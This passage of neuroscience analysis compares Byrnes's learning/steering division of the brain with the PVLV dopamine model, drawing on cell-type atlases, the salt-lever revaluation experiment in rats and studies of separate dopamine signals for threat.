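In 2023, several groups, including Chen and Macosko's own, published atlases of the whole mouse brain that classify neurons by which genes are active in them. The groups found thousands of types, with the greatest variety in the brainstem, hypothalamus, thalamus and pallidum. The cortex, striatum, hippocampus and cerebellum each consist largely of the same types throughout, with modest local differences. Neuroscientists had once expected most of the variety to be in the cortex, which Richard Masland estimated in 2004 might contain as many as 1,000 cell types.

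Chen and Macosko express the contrast as two scaling laws. If a region has N neurons, the number of cell types is roughly

T = cNᵏ

where c is a constant. In the learning areas k is below 1, and in the steering areas it is above 1. With illustrative values of 0.2 and 1.2, a region with ten times as many neurons would have about 1.6 times as many types in the first case and 16 times as many in the second.

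They compare the steering areas to "business logic", the part of a company's software that handles particular tax rules or special cases. Byrnes uses the same comparison. For swallowing, for example, a circuit in the medulla has to activate dozens of muscles in the right order while taking account of breathing and of what is in the mouth and stomach. Little of that circuit would be useful for vomiting or sneezing.

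This is good evidence that the brainstem and hypothalamus evolved more specialised cells than the cortex did. It is weaker evidence about which areas learn, because an atlas of active genes does not show how a cell's connections change with experience. A region with hundreds of cell types could contain hundreds of small learning circuits. The variety of cell types also does not follow the proposed boundary exactly. The thalamus is among the most varied areas, but Chen and Macosko do not list it in either subsystem. They do not list the amygdala by name either, although most of the learning in PVLV takes place there or depends on it.

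Chen and Macosko thank Byrnes for inspiring the subsystem concept and for help with the writing, and they cite his series as a source for the split, so their paper is not independent support for his division. The atlases are independent of him, and anyone who rejects his theory still has to explain why the variety is where it is.

### Marblestone's version

The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone, who wrote the Asterisk essay mentioned earlier, proposed a similar idea in 2016. He suggested that evolution had given the brain many specialised training signals for different parts of the cortex. He now presents Byrnes's theory as an account of where those signals come from.

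His main example is a scientist who feels embarrassed after making a mistake in front of an admired colleague, although no innate circuit can contain the concept of a scientist. In Marblestone's account, a thought assessor starts with inputs from many cells in the cortex, keeps those that help predict a particular innate reaction, and weakens the rest. Over years of experience, cells that represent colleagues and mistakes could come to trigger a reaction that evolved for much simpler situations.

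Marblestone also uses songbirds to argue that the brain computes rewards in complicated ways. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises thousands of times. Its dopamine cells respond to how closely each note matches the memory, and the error signals fade when the bird sings to a potential mate. Byrnes had used a deliberately made-up bird whose brainstem could judge a good song from birth, whereas Marblestone's bird has to learn what a good song is before it can reward itself for singing one. If he is right, the reward depends on both subsystems, because the innate part supplies the urge to copy and a learned evaluator supplies the standard.

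He calls the theory "far from validated in its details" and thinks that testing it properly would require large brain-mapping projects. He also writes that if language models can reach general intelligence without a brain-like design, the theory has little to offer AI safety. The best anatomical evidence he cites is one of the 2023 atlases, by Chen and colleagues, and Chen and Macosko thank him for helpful conversations. These authors agree partly because they have influenced one another.

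### The likeness to the triune brain

Dividing the brain into an old part with instincts and a newer part that learns sounds like a theory that neuroscientists have long rejected. Paul MacLean and Carl Sagan popularised that theory in the 1960s and 1970s. It held that the brain has three layers that evolved one after another. The first was a "lizard brain" of brainstem and basal ganglia, the second was a limbic system that included the amygdala, hippocampus and hypothalamus, and the third was the neocortex.

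The evolutionary story is wrong because the earliest vertebrates, about half a billion years ago, already had forerunners of all three layers. The grouping also makes little sense in terms of function or embryonic development.

Byrnes admits the resemblance to MacLean's theory, which he calls "rubbish". In his version, both subsystems are ancient and have grown more elaborate together. He points out that fruit flies, whose last common ancestor with humans lived about 700 million years ago, send smell signals both to the mushroom body, which learns, and to the lateral horn, which handles innate responses. He also divides the brain differently, putting the striatum, which MacLean assigned to the lizard brain, in the Learning Subsystem and grouping the hypothalamus, which MacLean assigned to the limbic system, with the brainstem.

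Byrnes thinks that all human motivation, from hunger to the desire for justice, ultimately comes from innate drives in the Steering Subsystem. He therefore does not divide people into base urges and a reasoning self. Chen and Macosko defend the split between the two subsystems in similar terms. They say it concerns computation, not the order in which brain parts evolved.

This answers the evolutionary objection, the most damaging one. Byrnes goes further, arguing that flexible intelligence requires a large Learning Subsystem. The telencephalon, mostly cortex and striatum, makes up 87 per cent of the brain in humans, 79 per cent in chimpanzees, 77 per cent in some parrots, 51 per cent in chickens, 45 per cent in crocodiles and 22 per cent in frogs. This order gives his argument some support, and the parrot figure is particularly striking because the ancestors of parrots and mammals separated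 so long ago. But the same order would appear if the telencephalon came with useful innate circuits, so these figures do not show that it learns from scratch.

### The two divisions side by side

Even the early versions of PVLV fit Byrnes's division fairly well. In Vitay and Hamker's summary in *Timing and expectation of reward* (2014), the only part that does not learn is in the Steering Subsystem, and the three parts that learn are in the Learning Subsystem.

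In the 2020 version by Mollick and colleagues, every connection that learns still ends in the Learning Subsystem, but so do some fixed connections, including the US connections into the amygdala, the subtraction in its central part and the gates to the ventral striatum. Byrnes can treat these as innate wiring or training signals in a region that learns. His Learning Subsystem therefore contains both fixed and learned parts of PVLV, so a part that is fixed in PVLV does not necessarily belong to the Steering Subsystem.

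The pallidum is the least settled case. Byrnes originally put it in the Learning Subsystem with the rest of the telencephalon and moved it out in July 2024. He now thinks some parts work as an extension of the brainstem's arousal system, while others could belong to either subsystem, depending on what counts as part of a learning algorithm. Chen and Macosko count the whole pallidum as steering because its cell types are as varied as those of other steering areas.

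In PVLV, the ventral striatum can affect the lateral habenula only through the pallidum, which Mollick and colleagues do not model explicitly. *Multisystem regulation of reward and addiction*, a 2026 review, traces one such route from the striatum through the external pallidum, the subthalamic nucleus and the internal pallidum to the habenula. Striatal activity on this route should excite the habenula, because it silences cells that would otherwise inhibit the later stages. PVLV requires this excitation when an expected reward is due. The inhibitory effects in the model would require a different route, and any learning in the pallidum could change the balance between the two routes.

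The two divisions thus match for most of the structures in PVLV. Byrnes disputes the model's account of how its parts influence one another and which signals train them.

| PVLV component | Treatment in the 2020 model | Place in Byrnes's division |
|---|---|---|
| US inputs (lateral hypothalamus, parabrachial nucleus) | The experimenter's script supplies them | Steering |
| Cue inputs | The script supplies them | Both, since each subsystem has its own senses |
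| Context inputs (medial prefrontal cortex, hippocampus) | The script supplies them | Learning |
| Timing signal (orbitofrontal cortex) | The script supplies it | Learning |
| Basolateral amygdala | Cue and context connections learn; US connections are fixed | Learning |
| Central amygdala, lateral part | Cue connections learn; US connections are fixed | Learning |
| Central amygdala, medial part | Fixed | Learning |
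| Ventral striatum, patch and matrix cells | Connections from the timing signal and cues learn | Learning |
| Gates within the amygdala and from there to the ventral striatum | Fixed | Innate wiring within Learning |
| D1 and D2 receptor types | Fixed | Innate settings within Learning |
| Pallidum | No layer of its own; fixed signs stand in for it | Partly Steering for Byrnes; entirely Steering for Chen and Macosko |
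| Lateral habenula | Fixed | Steering |
| Rostromedial tegmental nucleus | Fixed; merged with the habenula | Steering |
| Pedunculopontine nucleus | Fixed | Steering |
| Dopamine cells, including the group that bursts at punishment | Fixed | Steering |

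## Whether learned value drives dopamine directly or through innate circuits

PVLV's fixed relays between the amygdala and the dopamine cells don't adjust for what the body needs. In Byrnes's account, circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem lie between the two and calculate what a prediction is worth to the animal at that moment, and the dopamine cells respond to the result. Both accounts predict the same dopamine response when a thirsty monkey sees a light that means juice. Their predictions differ when an outcome changes from bad to good, as very salty water does for an animal that is short of sodium.

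### A repulsive lever becomes attractive

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, trained 12 rats in a chamber where metal levers slid out of the walls. Just after one lever appeared, a tube squirted a 9 per cent salt solution into the rat's mouth, about three times as salty as seawater. Rats will not usually drink this by choice. A second lever predicted sugar solution and a third predicted nothing. The rats did not have to press the levers. They soon learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever and to turn away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

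After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that make the brain respond as if the body had lost sodium. The state was almost certainly new to them, because laboratory animals eat plenty of salt and almost never run short (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009, *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*). The next day the rats saw the levers again, at first without any salt or sugar.

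The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats approached it and began grasping, sniffing and nibbling it within seconds. They pressed it over 1,000 per cent more than on any earlier day. Their interest in the sugar lever did not change, and they still ignored the lever that predicted nothing.

In the second half of the session, the salt squirts resumed. Rats lick their paws and stick out their tongues when they like a taste, and these rats now did so 40 times as much as on any earlier day. Tasting the salt did not make the lever more attractive, so the lever seems to have gained its full value before any rat had found the solution pleasant.

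Five days later, with sodium back to normal, the lever was partly repulsive again. This reversal is weaker evidence than the first change, because the rats had already learned to dislike the solution when their sodium was normal. Robinson and Berridge accept that experience with the sugar lever may have helped the rats see a lever as attractive. But that cannot be the whole explanation, since the third lever did not become more attractive.

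### What PVLV predicts

To run this experiment in PVLV, a modeller first has to decide which unit stands for the salt solution. The rats find it disgusting during training, so the script would switch on a punishment unit, probably the one marked "other". The salt lever would strengthen its connections to that punishment's cells in the amygdala and ventral striatum. Suppose the matrix cells come to respond to the lever with a strength of 0.8. The habenula's activity then rises to 0.8 when the lever appears, nothing causes a burst, and, leaving out the gains, the dopamine signal is

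0 − 0.8 = −0.8

Depleting the rat's sodium changes none of these numbers. The script can change the value of a US by choosing a different unit, but no US arrives in the first half of the test. The lever cue keeps the same connections, so the model still predicts a pause. Repeated trials without salt would shrink the pause. A strong burst would occur only after the rat tasted the salt again and the script switched on a reward unit.

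Giving salt its own reward and punishment channels would not solve the problem. Only the punishment channel would be active during training, so the lever would have no learned connection to the reward channel. The context units could not produce a burst either, because a "low sodium" unit would reach only the evidence-against cells and could at most learn to weaken the expectation of punishment.

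O'Reilly and colleagues' 2014 foraging version includes bodily needs but fails for a different reason. Its learning rule and dopamine signal both contain the factor g, which represents how strongly the animal is pursuing a goal. A rat with plenty of sodium is not pursuing salt, so g is 0 and the rat learns nothing about which lever leads to salt. When the rat later needs salt, there is no stored estimate for g to multiply.

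To behave as the rats did, a model has to learn that the lever means salt without permanently storing whether salt is good. A simple version would be

signal = s × A

where A is the learned prediction of salt and s depends on the body. With A at 0.8, s at −1 when sodium is normal and s at +1 when it is low, the signal changes from −0.8 to +0.8 without any new learning. In Byrnes's account, a learned evaluator supplies A and the hypothalamus and brainstem supply s. His example is the reflex of salivating in anticipation of salt, which is a good sign in an animal that needs salt and a bad sign in one that has just eaten too much. PVLV cannot treat the same prediction both ways, because it labels each US as a reward or a punishment in advance.

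The idea that a cue's appeal depends on the body's current state is older than either account. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* traces it to Frederick Toates in the 1980s. Robinson and Berridge express it with the equation that Zhang and colleagues proposed. Leaving out later events, the cue's present value is

V = r + log κ

where r is the value learned in the past and κ represents the current state. When κ is 1, its logarithm is 0 and the old value stands. If r is −1 and κ rises to 7.4, the value becomes about +1.

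This describes how the salt lever's value changes, but not how the brain picks that lever. If the same κ applied to every cue, the third lever's value would rise from 0 to 2, but the rats ignored that lever. So κ must apply only to cues for salt, and something in the brain must match a lack of sodium with a prediction of salt. In Byrnes's proposal, innate circuits do this matching.

### How far the rats' behaviour shows what dopamine did

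Robinson and Berridge did not record dopamine cells in this experiment, so it does not directly test PVLV's account of them. In PVLV, dopamine affects behaviour by training it, but the rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared in the new state, before a dopamine burst could have trained them to do so. Either dopamine can also motivate an animal immediately, as Robinson and Berridge believe, or some other signal made the rats approach. If it was another signal, PVLV could be right about the dopamine cells but incomplete about behaviour.

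In 21 other rats, Robinson and Berridge measured Fos, a protein that builds up in cells after strong activity. When rats low in sodium saw the salt lever, Fos was more than 450 per cent above normal in the ventral tegmental area and up to 1,700 per cent above normal in part of the nucleus accumbens. Low sodium without the lever caused smaller increases in fewer places. These results make it more likely that the dopamine system took part. But the groups were small, the ventral tegmental area also contains cells that do not release dopamine, and Fos builds up too slowly to distinguish a burst at the lever from activity minutes later.

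Recordings of dopamine cells during the taste itself are clearer. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that a salty solution lowered dopamine cell activity in rats with normal sodium. After sodium depletion, the same solution caused larger peaks than sugar did. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* models such responses by adding a measure of bodily need to an otherwise ordinary reinforcement learner. PVLV can reproduce them more crudely, because the experimenter can switch on a punishment unit in one state and a reward unit in the other, but it has no comparable way to handle the lever.

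An animal's eagerness for salt is also a poor indicator of its dopamine activity. *Phasic Stimulation of Midbrain Dopamine Neuron Activity Reduces Salt Consumption* reports that stimulating dopamine cells in mice that were short of sodium made them eat less of the saltiest jelly on offer. The salt lever experiment is therefore strong evidence that the brain can revalue a learned prediction without new experience, but only weak evidence that dopamine cells signal the new value.

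### Whether a learned route could work in a new state

Byrnes reports that Jessica Mollick, the first author of the 2020 paper, told him that information about the body can travel from the hypothalamus to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and on to the ventral striatum. The published simulations do not include this signal, but the route would let PVLV respond differently to the same cue depending on whether the animal is hungry or full.

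Learned routes can change dopamine quickly when the animal knows the situation. Mollick and colleagues describe an experiment by Bromberg-Martin and colleagues in which monkeys looked at one of two targets. Only one target earned a reward in each block of trials, and the rewarded target switched between blocks. After one trial revealed a switch, the monkeys' dopamine cells responded to the other target according to its new value, which the monkeys had not yet experienced in that block. A rat that has often been hungry and often been full could learn to revalue food cues similarly.

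However, the monkeys had practised these swaps extensively, while the rats had probably never been short of sodium. If so, learning could not have set how connections from cells that represent low sodium affect the value of a salt cue. When those cells first became active, they might make the lever seem better, worse or no different. If they made it seem better in every rat, the connections must have had the right effect before learning. The signal would then pass through the cortex, but the value it gave the lever would be innate.

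Even a rat that had used its past rewards to build a model of which events are rewarding would face the same problem. On entering a new state, it could assume that nothing had changed, or it could become less certain and explore. The real rats instead went to the salt lever and continued to ignore the third one.

The best defence of a learned route is that the state was less new to the rat than it seems. A rat may have learned that food tastes better when it is hungry and water tastes better when it is thirsty, and may have noticed small changes in its appetite for mildly salty food. It could conceivably generalise from these experiences to a strong salt solution that it had always found disgusting. That is a lot for a rat to infer, but an experimenter could test the idea by raising rats on diets that keep their sodium steady.

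Other experiments suggest that animals sometimes have to learn how a new bodily state changes the value of a reward. Robinson and Berridge cite studies in which rats newly short of sodium did not perform actions that had previously earned salt until they had tasted salt again. Psychologists call this incentive learning. Byrnes's *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024) starts from the apparent contradiction between these two sets of results.

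Robinson and Berridge think the difference depends on whether a distinctive cue is present. Rats newly short of sodium will press a lever harder if that particular lever was previously paired with salt. They will also drink more of an almond or banana solution that they once tasted with salt. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* treats such findings as evidence that the body's state adjusts a learned value when the animal makes a choice.

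Byrnes's division into many learned evaluators could plausibly explain both sets of results. A lever in plain view may strongly activate the evaluator that predicts salt, giving innate circuits a specific prediction to respond to. Remembering an action may activate that evaluator only weakly, and the rat may rely more on a general sense, learned when salt was unpleasant, that the action was not worth repeating. That general sense would change only after the rat tasted salt again. On this reading, a learned value like PVLV's guides some behaviour, but other kinds of value do too.

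### MOTIVATOR

Another model, MOTIVATOR ("Matching Objects To Internal Values Triggers Option Revaluations"), gives the hypothalamus a central role. Dranias, Grossberg and Bullock (2007) introduced it in *Dopaminergic and Non-Dopaminergic Value Systems in Conditioning and Outcome-Specific Revaluation*. When a cue appears, the model's amygdala and lateral hypothalamus exchange signals to calculate what the predicted outcome is now worth to the animal, given what it lacks or has had enough of. Meanwhile, the ventral striatum and part of the prefrontal cortex calculate the reward the animal expects, and the model subtracts this expectation to get a prediction error.

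Byrnes thinks this puts the hypothalamus in the right position to make food attractive to a hungry animal and unattractive to a full one. He objects to the model's account of how the amygdala and hypothalamus work together. As he understands it, they follow adaptive resonance theory, Stephen Grossberg's account of how two layers of the cortex settle on a category for sensory input. In this account, the hypothalamus sends the amygdala a pattern of signals describing the state of the body. The amygdala finds the learned category that best fits the pattern and sends back an expected pattern, and learning adjusts the connections between the two regions.

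Byrnes argues that the amygdala does not need this kind of learning. The cortex has to discover its own categories, but the hypothalamus has a limited set of innate reactions, such as flinching and salivating. The amygdala only has to learn when to trigger flinching, not which pattern of hypothalamic activity amounts to a flinch.

Byrnes also doubts that the matching process could respond quickly enough to danger. Suppose a calm animal sees a red light that has always come before a shock. Every signal from its hypothalamus still indicates calm, so the amygdala might match the situation to the category for calm despite the light. To be useful, the amygdala should instead switch the hypothalamus to fear at once. Byrnes considers letting categories combine the light with the bodily state that followed it, but he thinks this would help with learning and not with recognition, because the fear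 signals are still absent when the light comes on.

These objections are tentative. Byrnes says he skimmed the paper, relied partly on Grossberg's later book, and could be mistaken. The objection about danger also depends on how much weight the matching process gives to the light.

The salt experiment raises a similar difficulty. During training, the rats always had normal sodium levels and found the salt that came with the lever disgusting. If seeing the lever brings back that whole pattern, a rat newly short of sodium should still find the lever repulsive. If it brings back only the taste of salt, and fixed connections in the hypothalamus combine that taste with the body's present need, the lever should become attractive at once. A model can therefore reproduce the result even if some hypothalamic connections learn, but the connections that match the taste of salt with a lack of sodium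 have to work from the start.

There is some evidence for circuits of this kind. According to NHPR's *Salty much?* (2023), a team led by Oka found neurons at the back of the mouse brain that increase the craving for salt when sodium falls. When researchers stimulate these neurons, the mice run to a source of sodium and start eating. Other neurons, towards the front of the brain, normally limit how much saltiness a mouse will accept, but a signal from the body overrides them when sodium is very low. These findings show that the brain has dedicated circuits for salt need and salt tolerance, but not whether the same circuits revalue a learned cue.

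### Connections from the amygdala

The amygdala's direct connection to the dopamine cells poses a problem for Byrnes. Mollick and colleagues cite tracing studies in which the medial part of the central amygdala projects to the midbrain dopamine areas, both directly and through the pedunculopontine nucleus. Stimulating this part of the amygdala makes dopamine cells burst or release dopamine. Byrnes doubts that evolution could simply wire a prediction of salt from the amygdala to the dopamine cells, since whether that prediction is good or bad depends on the animal's state.

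The direct connection might carry only predictions whose value seldom changes. The body's state might also affect the amygdala itself. Robinson and Berridge note that aldosterone, a hormone that rises when sodium is low, acts on cells in the central amygdala as well as in the hindbrain. If the hormone changes which amygdala cells can drive dopamine, the direct connection could carry a value that already reflects the body's needs. PVLV could include this as a fixed, hormone-sensitive switch on the amygdala's output, provided it no longer permanently labelled salt as a punishment. The judgement would then be innate, as Byrnes proposes, but made inside a structure he assigns to the Learning Subsystem.

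The apparent lack of a connection from the amygdala to the lateral habenula seems at first to favour Byrnes. Mollick and colleagues would have found such a connection more natural than the path PVLV uses for shock cues, which runs through the matrix cells. Byrnes expects no such connection, because he thinks the amygdala sends its predictions to the hypothalamus and brainstem, which evaluate them and then signal the habenula. He thinks the ventral striatum has its own path to the habenula because the brain needs to subtract expected reward from actual reward.

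But the gap fits both accounts, since each provides a way around it. The last step of Byrnes's route has some anatomical support, because Mollick and colleagues cite a projection from the lateral hypothalamus to the habenula. They use it to explain how food quiets the habenula, whereas Byrnes would also use it for predictions. Their source is the 1977 study by Herkenham and Nauta, which they also cite as evidence of the gap. Modern tracing methods could reveal a sparse connection that the older study missed. PVLV would then have less reason to send shock cues through the matrix cells, and Byrnes would lose one of his arguments for an innate stage in between.

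Finding out which path carries the signal would be more informative. Researchers could teach rats that a cue means shock and then briefly silence the path to the habenula from either the ventral striatum or the hypothalamus. PVLV predicts that silencing the striatal path would remove the dopamine pause at the cue. Byrnes's account predicts a larger effect from silencing the hypothalamic path.

### An experiment that would decide the matter

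The most direct test would be to repeat the salt experiment while recording dopamine cells, focusing on the first time the salt lever appears after depletion. The third lever would control for any general increase in excitement. Some rats would have no history of sodium deficiency, while others would have been deficient once before and tasted strong salt then, with no lever present.

| Dopamine at the salt lever's first appearance after depletion | PVLV as published | PVLV with a learned signal for bodily state | Byrnes's account |
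|---|---|---|---|
| Rats never short of sodium before | Pause | Pause, or no consistent change | Burst |
| Rats that tasted strong salt during an earlier deficiency | Pause | Possibly a burst | Burst |
| Rats never short of sodium before, with the path from prefrontal cortex to ventral striatum silenced | Pause | Pause | Burst |

A dopamine burst in rats with no earlier experience of sodium deficiency would show that PVLV needs an innate way to revalue predictions. If silencing the prefrontal path then removed the burst, Mollick would be right about the route, but the evaluation it carried could not have come from experience of sodium deficiency. A dopamine pause in rats that still rushed to the lever would count against Byrnes's account of dopamine and suggest that the amygdala influences approach by some other path.

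If a burst appeared, researchers could look for its source by stimulating the sodium-sensing neurons at the back of the brain in rats with normal sodium levels. If the salt lever then caused a burst, activity in those neurons would be enough to change the value of a learned prediction. Researchers could also block aldosterone's action in the central amygdala of sodium-depleted rats to test whether the change happens there instead.

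## Whether one dopamine signal can train every learned evaluator

One main dopamine signal trains all of PVLV's learned parts, so the model has to label salt as a reward or a punishment in advance. At any moment, every learning cell in the 2020 model receives the same dopamine value. The D1 label on cells that predict food and the D2 label on cells that predict shock therefore set food as good and shock as bad before the first trial.

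This arrangement addresses a difficulty that arises because the amygdala, ventral striatum and lateral habenula all handle both rewards and punishments. Mollick and colleagues argue that an animal learning which actions to repeat needs a dopamine signal with the same meaning in both settings. Otherwise, a dopamine burst might encourage an action that led to food in one case and an action that led to a shock in another.

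A single signal causes problems when good and bad things happen together. Suppose a light comes on just before food and a shock arrive together. The dopamine cells cannot burst for the food cells and pause for the shock cells at the same time. In the ventral striatum, the direction of learning depends on dopamine alone, so a burst would weaken the light's connections to the shock cells even though the shock came. The amygdala is partly protected because each US activates its own cells there through fixed connections, and equation 1 uses the size of the dopamine signal without its sign. A burst would dampen the shock cells a little, but they could still learn that the light predicts shock.

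### One reaction with two meanings

Byrnes thinks the amygdala has different zones for different reactions, such as flinching or salivating, whereas PVLV has different cells for different unconditioned stimuli. He objects that fixed "good" or "bad" labels suit only some reactions. Cringing generally accompanies bad events and relaxing accompanies good ones, but salivating in anticipation of salt can accompany either.

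A small example shows how this would disrupt learning. Suppose cells in the ventral striatum predict salt with a strength of 0.2, and salt worth 1 then arrives. The prediction was too low by 0.8, whatever the animal's sodium level. But the main dopamine signal depends on whether the salt was welcome:

| Sodium level | Error in predicting salt | Main dopamine signal | Effect on D2 cells that predict salt |
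|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | +0.8 | Pause | Strengthens their inputs, correctly |
| Low | +0.8 | Burst | Weakens their inputs, incorrectly |

Giving the cells D1 receptors would correct the second row but make the first wrong. Using separate reward and punishment units for salt avoids the conflict, but what the animal learns in one state doesn't help it in the other.

Another solution is to train these cells without dopamine. Byrnes reads the MOTIVATOR model as doing this for the connections between the amygdala and the hypothalamus. He accepts this could be right, but suggests a different dopamine signal might train them instead.

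### Three kinds of training loop

In *Big picture of phasic dopamine*, Byrnes proposes that different circuits receive different dopamine signals. Each circuit is a loop from the cortex through the striatum, pallidum and thalamus and back to the cortex. He compares their training to three ways a teacher might mark a multiple-choice test.

The main reward prediction error is like a single grade that a teacher writes at the top of a paper, because it reflects how well things are going for the animal overall. Byrnes expects it to train circuits that weigh very different goods against each other, such as when deciding whether to go out in the rain or eat the cheese now.

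A subsystem could learn more from its own reward than from a shared one, because it would not get credit or blame for what the rest of the brain did. Byrnes's best example is birdsong. Fewer than 15 per cent of the dopamine cells in a songbird's ventral tegmental area project to the parts of the brain that control singing, but those cells signal errors in the song. Most of the cells that project to other movement areas do not signal these errors. He also suggests that circuits for fine movement could have a reward for speed and low effort, but he had not found evidence that dopamine signals of this kind go specifically to those circuits.

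Finally, the teacher could write in the correct answers. This is supervised learning, and Byrnes thinks it trains reactions such as flinching. If a ball hits an animal on the head, innate circuits can work out that it should have flinched a moment earlier. The error for reaction i can be written as

δᵢ = yᵢ − pᵢ

where pᵢ is how strongly the loop called for the reaction, and yᵢ is 1 if the reaction turned out to be appropriate and 0 if it did not. If the flinching loop was active at 0.2 when the ball hit, its error is +0.8. The main reward signal would be negative at the same moment, but a negative reward does not show which reaction would have been better.

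Reward learning and supervised learning also need different rules in the cells that receive dopamine. Suppose a burst of dopamine arrives when a loop has been silent. If the burst is a reward, some other loop probably led to it, so the silent loop should become less active in similar situations. If the burst is a correction, the silent loop should have been active and should become more active next time.

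Byrnes has since rejected much of the post's neuroanatomy, but he still mostly stands by its reasons for having supervised learning and more than one reward signal. His later series keeps supervised learning in the form of thought assessors but leaves out local rewards for brevity.

### PVLV's unused second signal

The 2020 model has a second dopamine unit, which bursts at punishments, but this unit does not affect any learned connection. Mollick and colleagues include it "largely for illustrative purposes". Byrnes is therefore right that varied dopamine signals play no part in how PVLV learns.

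The unit is based on cells that Brischoux and colleagues reported in the ventral tegmental area in 2009. Mollick and colleagues are not certain that these cells release dopamine, because cells that release glutamate, an excitatory transmitter, are mixed in with the dopamine cells there. If the reported cells do release dopamine, their bursts might help an animal stop freezing and look for a way to escape.

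### Two pathways for reward and aversion

Lammel, Lim and colleagues (2012), in *Input-specific control of reward and aversion in the ventral tegmental area*, tested whether different dopamine cells can have opposite effects on behaviour. They used light to activate one of two inputs to the ventral tegmental area in mice, either from the laterodorsal tegmentum, a brainstem area that excites dopamine cells, or from the lateral habenula. Each mouse received the stimulation in one chamber of a box during a 30-minute session. The researchers tested the mice the next day with the light off.

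| Input stimulated | Time in that chamber, relative to before training | Same measure in control mice |
|---|---|---|
| Laterodorsal tegmentum | 1.32 (8 mice) | 0.96 (7 mice) |
| Lateral habenula | 0.76 (9 mice) | 0.99 (11 mice) |

PVLV could explain both results with a single signal that bursts in one case and pauses in the other. But the habenula also excites some dopamine cells. In slices of brain tissue, its fibres excited every dopamine cell tested that projected to the medial prefrontal cortex, and none of those that projected to the nucleus accumbens. Fibres from the laterodorsal tegmentum excited every tested cell that projected to an outer part of the accumbens, but only about 10 per cent of those that projected to the prefrontal cortex. Each group had only 4 to 17 cells.

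A drug experiment makes the single-signal explanation less likely. When Lammel and colleagues blocked D1 receptors in the medial prefrontal cortex just before stimulating the habenula, the mice did not come to avoid the chamber. Their ratio was 0.95, compared with 0.75 in mice given an inactive injection. If the aversion had come only from a pause in the main dopamine cells, blocking dopamine in the prefrontal cortex should have made little difference.

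This is good evidence for a second dopamine signal that affects behaviour, but that signal may not be a teaching signal. *Dopamine enhances signal-to-noise ratio in cortical-brainstem encoding of aversive stimuli* reports that prefrontal dopamine makes responses to aversive events stand out more from background activity. In Lammel's experiment, the drug could have made the stimulation less unpleasant instead of preventing the mice from learning about the chamber.

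### A separate signal for threats

The best evidence for a separate teaching signal comes from the tail of the striatum, its rearmost part. Menegas, Babayan and colleagues (2017), in *Opposite initialization to novel cues in dopamine signaling*, used implanted optical fibres to measure the combined activity of dopamine axons in different parts of the striatum. In 12 mice, axons in the tail responded strongly the first time the mice smelled a new odour, and the response shrank over 30 presentations. Axons in the ventral striatum, measured in 13 mice, did not respond to the new odour. Leaving out expected water briefly reduced axon activity in the ventral striatum but not in the tail.

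These recordings alone show only that dopamine responses vary, since cells can respond to novelty without teaching the animal anything. The tail's response to water was also misleading, because it shrank when the researchers masked the noise of the water delivery (Watabe-Uchida and Uchida, 2019, *Multiple Dopamine Systems*).

Menegas, Akiti and colleagues (2018), in *Dopamine neurons projecting to the posterior striatum reinforce avoidance of threatening stimuli*, then tested the signal's effect by stimulating dopamine axons. Mice chose between two sides to get water, and on one side they also received a brief stimulation. Stimulating axons in the ventral striatum made the mice favour that side, while stimulating those in the tail of the striatum made them avoid it. The stimulation came with the outcome, not during the choice, so it probably affected what the mice learned, though Watabe-Uchida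 and Uchida do not completely rule out a direct effect on current behaviour.

Destroying the dopamine cells that project to the tail of the striatum stopped mice from favouring the side without an air puff, but they still learned to avoid a bitter taste or a smaller amount of water. Blocking D1 receptors in the tail also impaired learning from air puffs. These results support a separate teaching signal much more strongly than the recordings do, because removing the signal removed one kind of learning and spared others. They also show that the signal concerns external threats, not bad outcomes in general. *Double threat in striatal dopamine signaling* (Siciliano, Mills and Tye, 2018) accordingly describes separate dopamine systems for value and threat.

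Connecting PVLV's second unit to some learning cells would not reproduce these results. Its activity is the reverse of the main unit's, so it should burst when expected juice does not come, but dopamine axons in the tail of the striatum do not respond to missing rewards. The ventral striatum, where PVLV places its patch cells, also sends little input to the dopamine cells that project to the tail, though it is a major source of input to the seven other groups of dopamine cells that Watabe-Uchida and Uchida compared. The patch cells are therefore unlikely to be what reduces the response to a predicted threat.

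Newer work strengthens the case. Zafiri, Salinas-Hernández and colleagues (2024) report in a conference abstract that dopamine cells projecting to the tail of the striatum signal errors in predicting aversive events and are needed while animals acquire a fear. In *Dopamine in the tail of the striatum facilitates avoidance in threat–reward conflicts*, Tsutsui-Kimura, Tian and colleagues (2025) had mice pursue rewards while a moving object was present. Dopamine in the tail promoted avoidance of the object, even when avoiding it meant losing rewards.

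Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues also found that D1 cells in the tail promoted both avoidance and the prediction of threats, whereas no D1 cell in PVLV ever predicts a punishment. The model's rule that bursts strengthen D1 cells could still be right, because threats cause bursts in the tail. But D1 cells do not represent "good" throughout the brain, because what they come to represent also depends on which dopamine cells supply them. PVLV does not model the tail, so the finding limits where its labels apply but does not contradict its account of the ventral striatum.

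Byrnes had suggested a different role for dopamine in the tail. The tail receives signals from visual areas that recognise objects, and he proposed that a burst of dopamine might reinforce attention to a danger, such as a lion hidden in grass. Better attention could help a mouse avoid a moving object, but his proposal explains the air-puff results less well, since a mouse does not need to search its surroundings to notice an air puff.

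### Whether each reaction has its own error signal

Adding a threat signal still leaves far fewer than the dozens of signals that Byrnes's supervised loops require. He points to a 1967 experiment in which stimulating different parts of the amygdala in anaesthetised cats caused sniffing, licking, salivation, urination or defensive behaviour. This supports separate zones for different reactions, but it is not evidence that separate dopamine signals train them. Byrnes wrote that he had found no particularly good evidence for or against such signals.

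The available recordings seem at first to be evidence against a dopamine error signal for flinching, which should not respond to rewards such as food. The review *Dopaminergic circuits underlying associative aversive learning* describes dopamine axons in the basolateral amygdala and the lower part of the nucleus accumbens that respond to both aversive events and rewards. It concludes that the accumbens axons probably signal how important an event is, not how bad it is.

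However, these recordings combine the activity of many axons. If some carried errors for flinching and others carried errors for salivating, the total would rise after either a shock or a drop of juice. Recording the axons one at a time could distinguish the two explanations. If Byrnes is right, some should respond to an unexpected blow but not to food, and should respond much less if the animal had already flinched.

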